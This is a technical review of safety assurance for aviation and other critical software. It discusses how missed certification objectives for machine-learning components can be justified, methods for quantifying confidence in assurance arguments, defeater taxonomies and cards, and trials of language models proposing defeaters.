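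European approval of that argument is uncertain. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA does not allow a machine learning component's level to be reduced merely because it is part of a larger system. The runway team has a better reason, since it added a second network and a monitor specifically to contain failures. But EASA also wants developers to apply the full rigour of the component's assigned level, so the team would have to persuade the agency that Level D was the right one.

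### What the new standards change

Developers will soon have a standard written for machine learning, but it was still a draft in early December 2026. A 2025 slide presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives December 31, 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

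The first edition will cover only Levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, the committee had not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. A developer of the autonomous version of the runway system would therefore still have no dedicated standard.

EASA is also writing its own rules on AI. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a third issue of its AI guidance, proposed in June 2026. The third issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and EASA took comments on it until August 12 (EASA, 2026). EASA planned a second rule proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

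These documents deal with the traceability gap mainly by replacing the objective. When the runway team compared its 23 objectives with EASA's guidance in 2023, it found no equivalent for any of the four that relied on mitigation. EASA instead wants developers to document the whole path from raw data to the finished network, so that engineers can work out how they produced a particular version. It also sets objectives for data quality, performance on independent test data, and limits on how much worse the network could do on new inputs.

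A developer who follows the European guidance may therefore have no missed traceability objective to record. The developer still has to use evidence about data and performance to address the doubt that the network might do something unintended. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. In an assurance case, these measures would address a defeater to the safety claim, even though the compliance claim had no defeater.

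*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. It also identifies a remaining traceability problem, which is how to link the aircraft's operating conditions to the conditions set for the machine learning component, and then to the individual networks. A developer could still lack one of these links and have to record the gap.

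The FAA has started with individual applications instead. In its AI roadmap, the agency asks developers to show that an AI system's decisions can be traced to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The agency also wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. It is concerned that the new standard focuses too much on the development process.

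In the United States, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. It deliberately chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to use without exposing flights to much risk. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA then approved a method of compliance for this use.

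That agreement supports the claim that the planned evidence is acceptable to the authority, a claim the runway study cannot support. It does not show that the finished network is safe, and it applies to a function that only gives advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA gave the network no relief for being only one component of a larger system, so the American example gives developers little reason to expect that they can reduce a network from Level C to Level D.

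An assurance case can also replace the usual tables. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied the Overarching Properties approach, in which developers argue from stated premises that a product has certain general properties. Their example is an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Under this approach, a missing trace would matter only if a premise depended on it, and developers would then have to defend that premise another way.

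### Scoring other evidence in UK defence

The runway team had to find a substitute for each difficult objective separately. Standish, an engineer at Dstl, looked for a general method of combining substitutes for military software. In the thesis *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (2020), Standish argues that accepting only evidence about the development process can exclude sound technical solutions. Standish considers 13 kinds of evidence for aircraft software, including testing, staff competence, service history and reliability modelling.

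In Standish's framework, assessors describe each item of evidence by a set of attributes, including how it relates to the other items. They record their judgements in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "this evidence is strong" to be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so an assessor could rate a service record as mostly strong but partly moderate. The framework combines the judgements and displays how confidence passes through the collection.

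A genetic algorithm then searches for a good combination by generating many candidates, keeping the better ones and varying them to produce the next set. The framework also accounts for practical matters such as time and cost, so a project could compare an expensive reconstruction of missing design records with a cheaper mix of tests and service data.

Standish applied the framework to several defence case studies and concluded that a mix of independent kinds of evidence can show as much compliance as complete evidence about the development process. This is encouraging for developers who cannot reconstruct a missing process, as often happens with software bought from another industry. However, this conclusion is about compliance as assessors judge it. Showing equivalent safety would require comparing in-service failures of software assured in each way.

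An overall score can also hide a missed purpose. Suppose a navigation unit has an excellent service record but no evidence about a mode that crews have never used. The record might raise the total enough to offset the missing evidence, although it has no bearing on that mode. A careful assessor could notice the problem using Standish's attributes for how items relate to one another. Entering the gap as a defeater would expose it more directly, because the top claim could not become true unless the service record resolved that particular doubt.

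### Compensating measures in UK nuclear safety

The British nuclear industry uses both standards and safety cases. Licensees have to produce safety cases, as *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* explains, and the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles set high-level goals for them. But the principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards where a system's reliability depends heavily on software.

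Licensees have to make this demonstration in two parts. Under "production excellence", they show that the developers used good design practice, quality assurance and thorough testing from the first specification to the installed system. Under "independent confidence building", people independent of the supplier examine the finished software and the test programme. If production excellence has a weakness, the licensee has to apply compensating measures that target it.

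This last condition resembles the rule that a conversion has to address the original defeater. Suppose the supplier of a reactor protection system kept no record of its code reviews. A new review of the finished code would be a suitable compensating measure, because reviewers would look for the same faults. Another month of routine testing might raise general confidence but would miss some of the faults that reviewers find.

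Independent confidence building is close to a secondary case, but licensees need it even when they have found no weakness in production, and it produces new evidence about the software as well as reasons to trust the old evidence. If the independent team finds a fault, that fault belongs in the primary case as a defeater. Licensees also have to avoid counting the same work twice. If the new code review is already making up for the missing records, it adds less confidence than it would if production had no gaps.

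### How much a missed objective matters

All these methods assume that an objective contributes something to safety that developers can replace. There is little evidence of how large that contribution is. After a 2014 workshop on the question, Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that software safety standards work, and little agreement on what "work" would mean (*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*).

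The usual argument for DO-178C is aviation's good safety record, but the standard may not be the reason for that record. Developers who are careful enough to follow the standard might build safe software anyway. Nobody has accurately measured the correlation between following the standard and software safety, and a standard that worked for older aircraft may work less well for more complex and autonomous ones.

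Serious accidents are also too rare to reveal the effect of skipping one objective. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year with software that caused a catastrophe once in a billion hours, the expected interval between catastrophes would be 20 years. If skipping an objective doubled the rate, the interval would fall to ten years, and investigators could wait decades without detecting the change.

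Graydon and Holloway give four accounts of how a standard might work, and each implies a different consequence of missing an objective. A standard might reduce uncertainty by acting as a series of filters, each of which catches faults that others miss. It might prevent particular mistakes that have caused trouble before. It might make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out of the industry. Or it might give certifiers the power to insist on a safer design.

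If each objective acts as a filter for faults, the harm from missing one depends on what the other filters catch. Suppose tests catch 90% of faults, and reviews catch 80% of whatever the tests miss. Together they let 2% through, compared with 10% without the reviews. But if the reviews caught only faults that the tests also caught, dropping them would make no difference. The same missed objective could therefore be serious in one project and harmless in another, which is a good reason to argue about its purpose in each case.

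On the third account, a skilled team might lose very little by missing an objective. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. On the fourth account, the certifier's response matters more than the gap. An untraceable network could even lead to a safer aircraft, if the certifier responded to the missing traces by demanding a monitor that the developers would not otherwise have added.

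Software that meets its requirements can still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements cause more trouble than faulty implementation. If so, a developer who missed an objective on code coverage might do more for safety by re-examining the requirements than by finding another way to measure coverage. But the coverage gap would remain in the argument, and the developer would still have to justify accepting it.

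Researchers could test individual objectives more easily than whole standards. For example, they could plant faults in a program and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without traces to the requirements. An experiment like this can show cause and effect, but professional engineers are hard to recruit, and the programs have to be small enough for volunteers to review. The benefit of a technique may also change when developers combine it with others. Surveys would be easier, but they would measure only what engineers believe about the effects of traceability.

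Case studies by developers are inconclusive because the developers assess their own work. The runway team, for example, designed the system, chose which objectives to analyse and judged whether it had met them. Its results show that a team can build such an architecture and write a justification for every difficult objective it analysed, but not that a certification authority would accept the justifications or that the system would be as safe as one whose developers had met the objectives. Developers who fail to find a plausible justification also have less reason to publish, so the available examples probably make the task look easier than it is.

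In a more demanding test of the runway system, an independent team would photograph real signs in conditions that neither simulator reproduced well, run the photographs through both networks, and count how often the networks agreed on a wrong answer or failed to report a sign. The safety claim depends on those two rates whether or not the weights can be traced.

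## Tests of numerical confidence: can the gain be measured?

Developers expect confidence in a safety claim to rise when they answer a defeater, and measuring the gain would help them choose between two repairs. Researchers have proposed measuring it by counting the doubts that developers remove, by weighing the evidence that removes them, or by grading confidence in words that a program can combine. All of these methods give a result for a small example, but the main tests so far have been discouraging about whether a regulator could rely on such a result for a real system.

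### Counting eliminated doubts

A Baconian probability, written i|n, means that developers have identified n reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated i of them. The 4/8 score for the program with four blocks of code is an example.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, use the keypad of a medical device as another. The developers claim that its markings are unambiguous, because experts found no ambiguity in the design and the logs show no user errors. There are six specific doubts about this evidence:

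- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users in the trials may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

The developers have eliminated the first four doubts, so the score is 4|6.

Suppose a nurse now points out that nobody has checked the markings under the dim lights of a night ward. The score falls to 4|7, although the keypad hasn't changed. The lower score fairly describes what the developers know, since 4|6 left out a doubt that already existed. But a team that stops looking for doubts early will keep a better score than one that continues. A team at 4|6 could also add four trivial doubts, eliminate them all and report 8|10, with the original two doubts still open.

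The score also depends on how finely the developers divide their doubts. If they split "the users were atypical" into separate doubts about age, eyesight and language, 4|6 becomes 4|8 without anyone learning anything new.

Goodenough and colleagues are mainly interested in the doubts that remain, not the total number of defeaters. Graydon argues in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that a Baconian score of "3 of 4" is meaningful only to someone who knows what the four defeaters are, or how thoroughly suitable people searched for others. The full argument contains this information but is too long to serve as a summary. The score is therefore most useful next to a list of the open doubts.

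### Weighing one test result

Good's confirmation measure, which the 2024 propagation rules can use to judge evidence, takes account of how strong the evidence is:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Suppose the untraceable image classifier passes a set of tests written from its requirements. The table shows the measure for two claims, calculated with invented probabilities and base-10 logarithms. The last column is for an assessor who was 50% confident in each claim before the tests.

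| Claim | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Good's measure | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier does everything the requirements call for | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.28 | 95% |
| The classifier does nothing else | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 51% |

The same test result is strong evidence for one claim and almost none for the other, because tests written from requirements rarely reveal unintended behaviour. Counting "testing completed" as one eliminated doubt would hide this difference.

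Good's measure gives the strength of the evidence, not the confidence that results. As Bloomfield and Rushby show, it is equivalent to the logarithm of

odds of C after the evidence / odds of C before it

where the odds are the probability that C is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the first row, the tests multiply the odds by 19. An assessor who started at 50% gains 45 percentage points, while one who started at 90% reaches 99.4% and gains only about nine. Both have seen evidence of the same weight.

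Running the same tests again would add almost nothing, because the classifier would pass again whether or not the claim was true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend looking for evidence that, given what has already been collected, would be surprising unless the claim were true. For this reason, static analysis, which examines code without running it, may add more than further tests.

Other confirmation measures can rank the same gains differently. Keynes's measure, log [P(C | E) / P(C)], compares the probability of the claim given the evidence with its probability before the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts could choose words that stand for numbers, such as "neutral" for 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99.

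| Change in the expert's view | Keynes's measure | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to confident | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Confident to very confident | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The move from neutral to confident is much the larger gain by Keynes's measure but slightly the smaller by Good's. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the measures can disagree but expect them to agree when evidence is strong. A team comparing two repairs would still have to choose a measure before seeing the results.

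Sceptics also doubt that people can estimate these probabilities. In a well-known experiment, psychologists described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people were judging how well the description supported each statement, and that confirmation measures capture this. But if people report support when asked for a probability, assessors may also be entering measures of support into formulas that require probabilities.

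### Grading confidence in words

Diemert and Weber designed the language *Certus* for people who prefer to describe their confidence with words such as "high" rather than choose between numbers such as 0.92 and 0.93. Each word is represented by a fuzzy set, to which a number can belong fully or partly. For example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and values a little outside that range belong partly. For each argument step, the user writes a rule that determines confidence in the parent claim from confidence in the claims, evidence and defeaters below it.

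Certus treats a defeater as a negative premise. High confidence in a defeater means that the doubt is credible, so it lowers confidence in the claim above. For a claim challenged by a single defeater, Diemert and Weber provide `boundedInvert`, an operation that reverses the defeater's grade but never returns more than "high". If reviewers have high confidence in the defeater "the test images omit night flights", confidence in the claim that the images are representative is low. If the developers then add night images and confidence in the defeater drops to low, confidence in the claim rises to high, but reducing the doubt further does not raise it any more.

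The cap reflects Diemert and Weber's view that resolving doubts can add only limited confidence without positive evidence for the claim, whereas Goodenough and colleagues describe a score of n|n as total confidence. Neither position is based on data about how often such claims turn out to be true.

Certus also has a built-in rule, `FUSE`, for combining several nodes. It converts each grade to a score from 0 ("zero") to 6 ("certain"), negates the scores of defeaters, takes the average and rounds down. A medium premise (3) and a very low one (1) average 2, which is "low". The rule's results are harder to accept when defeaters are included. If a claim has very high support (5) and one defeater that the developers have completely refuted (0), the published description, taken literally, gives an average of 2.5, which rounds down to "low". The same support without the defeater would give "very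 high".

Certus checks every propagation rule against 12 rules that Diemert, Weber and colleagues had published earlier, to catch formulas that mishandle defeaters. Before calculating any confidence, it checks both the user's own rules and those generated by built-in operations such as `FUSE`. The check is necessary because users can write any propagation rules they like, so nobody can show in advance that all of them will treat defeaters properly. However, a rule that passes the check can still be applied to a poor judgement of the evidence.

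Diemert and Weber tried a prototype on part of an assurance case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. One of their rules limits the credit from inspecting source code to "high", however good the inspection, because inspection alone cannot justify very high confidence in how software behaves. They found the overall result consistent with an earlier numerical method, which gave 0.39 for the same argument, though they thought 0.39 was perhaps a little low. This agreement shows only that the two methods are similar, since nobody knows the correct value. They say studies of usability and trustworthiness are still needed.

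### Graydon and Holloway's altered examples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 proposals, but not Certus, which is more recent. Five of the 12 used Bayesian belief networks, which are graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach that separates disbelief from uncertainty. One used weighted averages.

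Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's worked example. They then changed the facts of the example but kept its formulas and, where possible, its weights, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 proposals. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for a fair counterexample.

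Graydon and Holloway's clearest example uses a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which gives each claim scores for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty that add up to 1. The original argument covered two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21 and then damaged the evidence for one hazard.

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
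| The proof for one hazard is worthless, because engineers entered its premises wrongly | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history shows one hazard occurring far too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

The scores hardly move because the method averages the hazards with equal weights. In the second row, the calculation is (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument when its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency, so all three versions would pass. Graydon and Holloway found that in six of the proposals, good evidence could mask missing or contrary evidence.

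Three proposals were also sensitive to how analysts divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, leaving three in all, without changing the system or its evidence. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the argument became unacceptable. The 0.079 figure appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing the total for three hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a substantial and unjustified drop, but uncertainty is only about 0.07, so the argument would pass.

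A method by Cyra and Górski had the opposite fault. It multiplies beliefs about hazards, so small doubts build up quickly. Graydon and Holloway were certain that four of 20 hazards were under control, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about three. The method gave very low confidence in the system's safety. That result is plausible if "very high" means an 80% chance and the hazards are independent, because the chance that all 13 are under control is then only about 5%. The problem may lie in translating "very high confidence" into 80%.

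Other methods failed differently. In one, confidence in a list of hazards depended on whether there was information about the competence of the people who compiled it, so a list by two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could receive very high confidence. Another method gave 89.5% confidence in safety when confidence that the hazard list was complete was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway cut the latter to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

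These counterexamples show that a decision to put a system into service should not rest on the scores alone. As Graydon and Holloway say, the counterexamples do not show that probability theory or Dempster–Shafer theory is wrong. They also do not show how often the methods fail on ordinary arguments, or whether the methods do better than experts who use no formula. Answering those questions would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

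Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to collect such evidence. In the first, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Their opinions are weak evidence because they had no results to check for accuracy. In the second, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' answers varied when they assessed the same argument twice. However, Cyra and Górski had used the same student answers to calibrate the method, and the students may have been wrong.

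### Replies from defenders of quantification

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism and no longer recommend their own earlier methods for general use. Those methods multiplied confidence values or added up doubts, and nearly always gave a very low figure for the top claim, regardless of the argument.

The new method's calculation depends on why an argument step has several subclaims. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two techniques miss problems independently of each other, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so combined confidence is 99.5%. If static analysis finds only problems that testing also finds, confidence stays at 95%. Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim that the two techniques are diverse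 enough. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%.

For subclaims that cover separate parts of the risk, such as different hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. They admit that one weak subclaim among many would barely affect the average. They answer the masking examples with the soundness check, which comes before the calculation. Reviewers would not accept a worthless proof as support for a claim, so the top claim would be unsupported and no confidence would be calculated.

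Bloomfield and Rushby are less persuasive on the division of hazards. With equal weights, two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and each smaller subclaim would have less evidence behind it. That may be true of a test campaign split into ten parts, but 19 hazards can each have their own proof. Weighting by risk is a better answer, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten subclaims together keep the weight of the one they replaced.

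Bloomfield and Rushby also defend numbers as an aid to decisions. They note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a serious mistake. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on reassuring risk figures despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. In the 2026 edition of their report, logical soundness and the search for defeaters are still the main criteria, with numbers as an additional tool.

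Their new method handles the examples on which other methods failed, but they have not tested whether assessors who use it reach consistent or accurate figures. Graydon had proposed a simple experiment of this kind in his earlier paper. Researchers would give the same certification evidence to two groups of safety experts. One group would estimate confidence with a Bayesian network, the other with a simpler system such as red, amber and green labels. If the members of a group disagreed widely, some of their estimates must be wrong.

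### Scoring missed objectives

Standards already vary the amount of assurance they require without measuring how this affects confidence. Rushby (2017) points out that if the 71 objectives of DO-178C at Level A make a compelling case, the lower levels must make a weaker one, and that "we need some idea what is lost". He takes this as a reason to try to quantify confidence.

Counting the objectives that developers have met does not provide that measure, because it gives every objective the same weight. Suppose two Level C projects each meet 61 of 62 objectives. One cannot show that its executable code complies with the high-level requirements, so its software may be faulty. The other has not obtained the certification authority's agreement to its plan, and may only need a meeting to get it. Counts are also hard to compare across levels. A Level D project may meet all 26 of its objectives while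 a Level C project meets 58 of 62, yet the Level C developers have probably removed far more doubts about their software.

Objectives that developers have met also differ in how strong their evidence is. The earlier DO-178B has an objective to check the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the software can take to run. Graydon notes that developers can do this in several ways, some of which justify more confidence than others. Two projects could therefore both mark the objective as met even though one has much better evidence.

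Replacing the count with an average of confidence scores can hide a serious gap behind strong results. Suppose developers are 95% confident in 61 objectives and 5% confident in traceability. The equally weighted average is 93.5%, but if they give traceability 30% of the total weight, it drops to 68%. The weight therefore affects the result more than the evidence does, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such weights. Standish's fuzzy scoring of military software evidence could hide gaps in the same way.

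Requiring soundness first prevents the worst of this, because 61 excellent results cannot make up for an open traceability defeater.

Masking can return after reviewers accept an answer to the defeater. Suppose they are only 70% confident in that answer, compared with 95% for each of the other 61 objectives. An equal-weighted average gives 94.6%, while multiplying the values gives about 3%. Neither rule suits the objectives of DO-178C. Averaging is valid only if each objective covers a separate share of the risk, but reviews, traces and tests often catch the same faults. For multiplication to be valid, the doubts must be independent and safety must depend on every objective. A regulator would learn more from the 70% shown next to the traceability defeater than from either combined figure.

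A waiver also passes the soundness check, because the propagation rules treat an accepted risk as a refuted defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask assessors to estimate their confidence that each accepted risk is negligible, and to include that estimate in the calculation.

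## Surveys and trials: how defeaters are found and recorded

A standard's list of objectives makes part of the search for defeaters easy. An engineer working on the untraceable image classifier could look for the evidence that meets each objective and soon discover that the traces are missing. Much of this work is mechanical, and a program like the one by Ul Muram and colleagues can do it.

Other doubts are not on any list, so someone has to think of them. For example, if the standard doesn't cover the source of the test images, an engineer could check every objective and still not notice that the test and training images came from the same supplier. Nobody can prove that no other doubts remain, but a checklist of common defeaters can prompt people to think of more. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński used one to identify the defeaters in their case study.

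### A taxonomy of published defeaters

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, aimed to provide a more general checklist. They searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024, using terms such as "safety cases", "defeaters" and "doubts", and then followed citations. They excluded the many papers that contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters, and added arguments their own team had written for small drones. The final set contained six safety arguments from ten papers.

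Two of the researchers separately gave a code to each distinct defeater. They then merged overlapping codes and agreed on seven categories.

| Category | What is in doubt | Example from a drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Contextual | Whether assumptions hold during operation | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
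| Evidence validity | Whether the evidence is complete and trustworthy | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | Whether the requirements are complete, correct and current | The interference detector misses new forms of wireless communication |
| Structural | The design | A short circuit damages the only transmitter |
| Adversarial | Protection against deliberate harm | Someone jams the communications |
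| Uncertainty | What nobody knows or can predict | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The first category is the most detailed, with 18 fallacies from an earlier taxonomy. Some are hard to tell apart. Gohar and colleagues give "safe because it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as an example of the gambler's fallacy, but a reviewer could equally call it a hasty generalisation. They acknowledge that the categories overlap but do not report how often the two coders agreed.

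Gohar and colleagues evaluated the taxonomy by applying it to one new assurance case, which they were developing for a system that decides whether a drone may fly. They give plausible examples for each category but don't count how many defeaters the taxonomy covered or helped anyone find. They left user studies for later.

The taxonomy has no category for a missed objective. Missing test results would fit under evidence validity, or under the fallacy called "omission of key evidence". Missing traces are harder to place, because the requirements category covers missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements and includes traceability only as a remedy. An unsuitable objective, such as code coverage for a neural network, fits best under "inadequate metrics", a type of evidence validity defeater. The definition of contextual defeaters also mentions standards that do not hold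 in the operating environment, but the examples are about faults, human error, configuration, monitoring and weather. A team that used the taxonomy as its only checklist could therefore overlook a missed objective that it would find at once through a comparison with the standard.

### Defeater Cards

Years after someone records a defeater, a maintenance team may need to know who raised it, on what evidence, and whether the reason still applies. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this information in *Defeater Cards*. They surveyed 46 papers, mostly on assurance cases but also on documentation in fields such as AI auditing, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. For example, the record should identify the version of the system, the expertise of the people who raised the defeater, the conditions in which it applies and any risk that remains after mitigation.

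A card has a block of metadata followed by six questions. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for the image classifier.

| Part of the card | What it covers | Entry for the missing traces |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | TR-01; traceability; evidence validity; version 1.0; 5 December 2026; open |
| What? | Affected node, description, source | Affects the side claim that good results on representative images are enough for safety. Without traces, the tests may miss behaviour that no requirement calls for. Found by comparing the case with the standard. |
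| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | Tests written from requirements rarely reveal other behaviour. Assumes that nobody can match weights to requirements. High severity if the classifier detects aircraft. |
| Who? | People and tools involved, with expertise | A software safety engineer and a machine learning engineer; no automated tool |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the project | Present from the first training run; review after any retraining or change of use |
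| Where? | Component, operating context | The trained network, in all conditions of use |
| How? | Mitigation and monitoring, their reliability, limitations, residual risk | Proposed monitor to reject outputs outside set limits. Not yet tested. Will not catch wrong answers within the limits. Residual risk not yet estimated. |

This entry is more useful than a node that reads "traceability is missing", because a later engineer can see what would settle the doubt and when to look at it again. The card's single status is a problem, because a working monitor would resolve the doubt about safety but not the one about compliance. The developers would do better to write a second card for compliance and refer to it in the first.

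Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the form with two case studies. The first is a drone that uses radar, optical sensors and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The assurance case assumed that combining the sensors would make detection more reliable, but in some conditions the sensors disagreed and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card attributes this to an assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This would help with glare but not with radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. The defeater is still marked as open.

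The second case study is a circuit made of DNA strands, intended to detect the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Its timing drifted in the laboratory because the tolerances in the argument came from idealised conditions. The card lists the defeater as mitigated, but a careful reviewer might question this. The drift appeared consistently when a binding region on the strands, called a toehold, was six or seven units long, and the mitigation sets the length at five to seven. Both ranges are on one page, so the overlap is easy to notice. The researchers also adjusted the concentrations, which may have solved the problem.

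The form does not prevent clerical mistakes. In the drone example, the challenged claim is labelled G1.2 in the text but C3.2 on the card. Gohar and colleagues published 12 more cards from seven systems, but they have not yet studied how other engineers use the cards. They recommend starting with projects where one team develops the system and another maintains it. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers choose or omit defeaters to make a case look stronger than it is.

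### What makes a defeater useful

According to Gohar and colleagues, many defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". To be informative, a defeater has to explain what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies and why it matters. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a talk on using language models to find defeaters, gives two examples for adaptive cruise control. The first is that some unconsidered factor might undermine some claim in the case. This is probably true of every assurance case, and nobody could act on it. The second is that the case does not consider incorrect inputs from sensors, so the test objectives may be incomplete and claim 3150 may be unsupported. An engineer who reads this knows which claim to check and what to look for.

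Viger points out that a defeater must be informative, but that this is not enough. A defeater can be specific but wrong, for example if it concerns a sensor that the car does not have, or specific and correct but trivial. Researchers have therefore also judged whether defeaters are coherent, meaning free of invented facts, and whether they help the people developing the argument.

Even experts who use a simple scoring scheme often disagree. In a study by Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, two reviewers gave each defeater 0 for a missing "what", "where" or "why", 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the agreement between these reviewers with Cohen's kappa:

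κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of defeaters on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

For the cruise control case, the reviewers gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave a 2 to most defeaters, chance would produce 57% agreement, and κ is −0.02. The highest κ for any part of either case was 0.44. κ tends to be low when most scores are the same, so these values do not mean that the reviewers scored at random. But they gave different scores to 44% of the reasons, so any single reviewer's count of "good" defeaters is uncertain.

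### Language models that propose defeaters

Early work tested whether language models could answer questions about defeaters and produce examples of them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Some were about the notation, and others required an example, such as a claim with a rebutting defeater. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. Good answers to these questions do not show that a model can find flaws in a real assurance case.

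Other researchers have used language models to look for defeaters in actual assurance cases, as members of the taxonomy team did in *CoDefeater* (2024). One way to test the models is to compare their defeaters with ones people have already found. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes such a test, which used 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. Assessors rated each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match, and the model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.

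Graydon and Lehman of NASA surveyed 14 works, six of them about generating defeaters, and criticised both the quizzes and the matching tests. They objected that the answers to the quiz questions are in online manuals, and that the examples in the matching tests came from papers published before the models' training ended. A model might therefore have reproduced defeaters from its training data. The examples were also small and academic, with little of the material that a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that no study had shown that the models were effective.

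Viger, Murphy and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking the developers of two industrial cases whether GPT-4's defeaters were reasonable. One case, with 317 nodes, was for adaptive cruise control. The other, with 506 nodes, was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. GPT-4 generated 171 defeaters for nine fragments of these cases, and the developers confirmed 25% of them, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

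Viger adds results from further reviews and from a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Defeaters with a concrete "what", "where" and "why" | About 52% |
| Defeaters too irrelevant or incoherent to repair | About 5% |
| Defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | About 32% |
| Defeaters that only the model found | About 30% |
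| Defeaters that only people found | About 23% |

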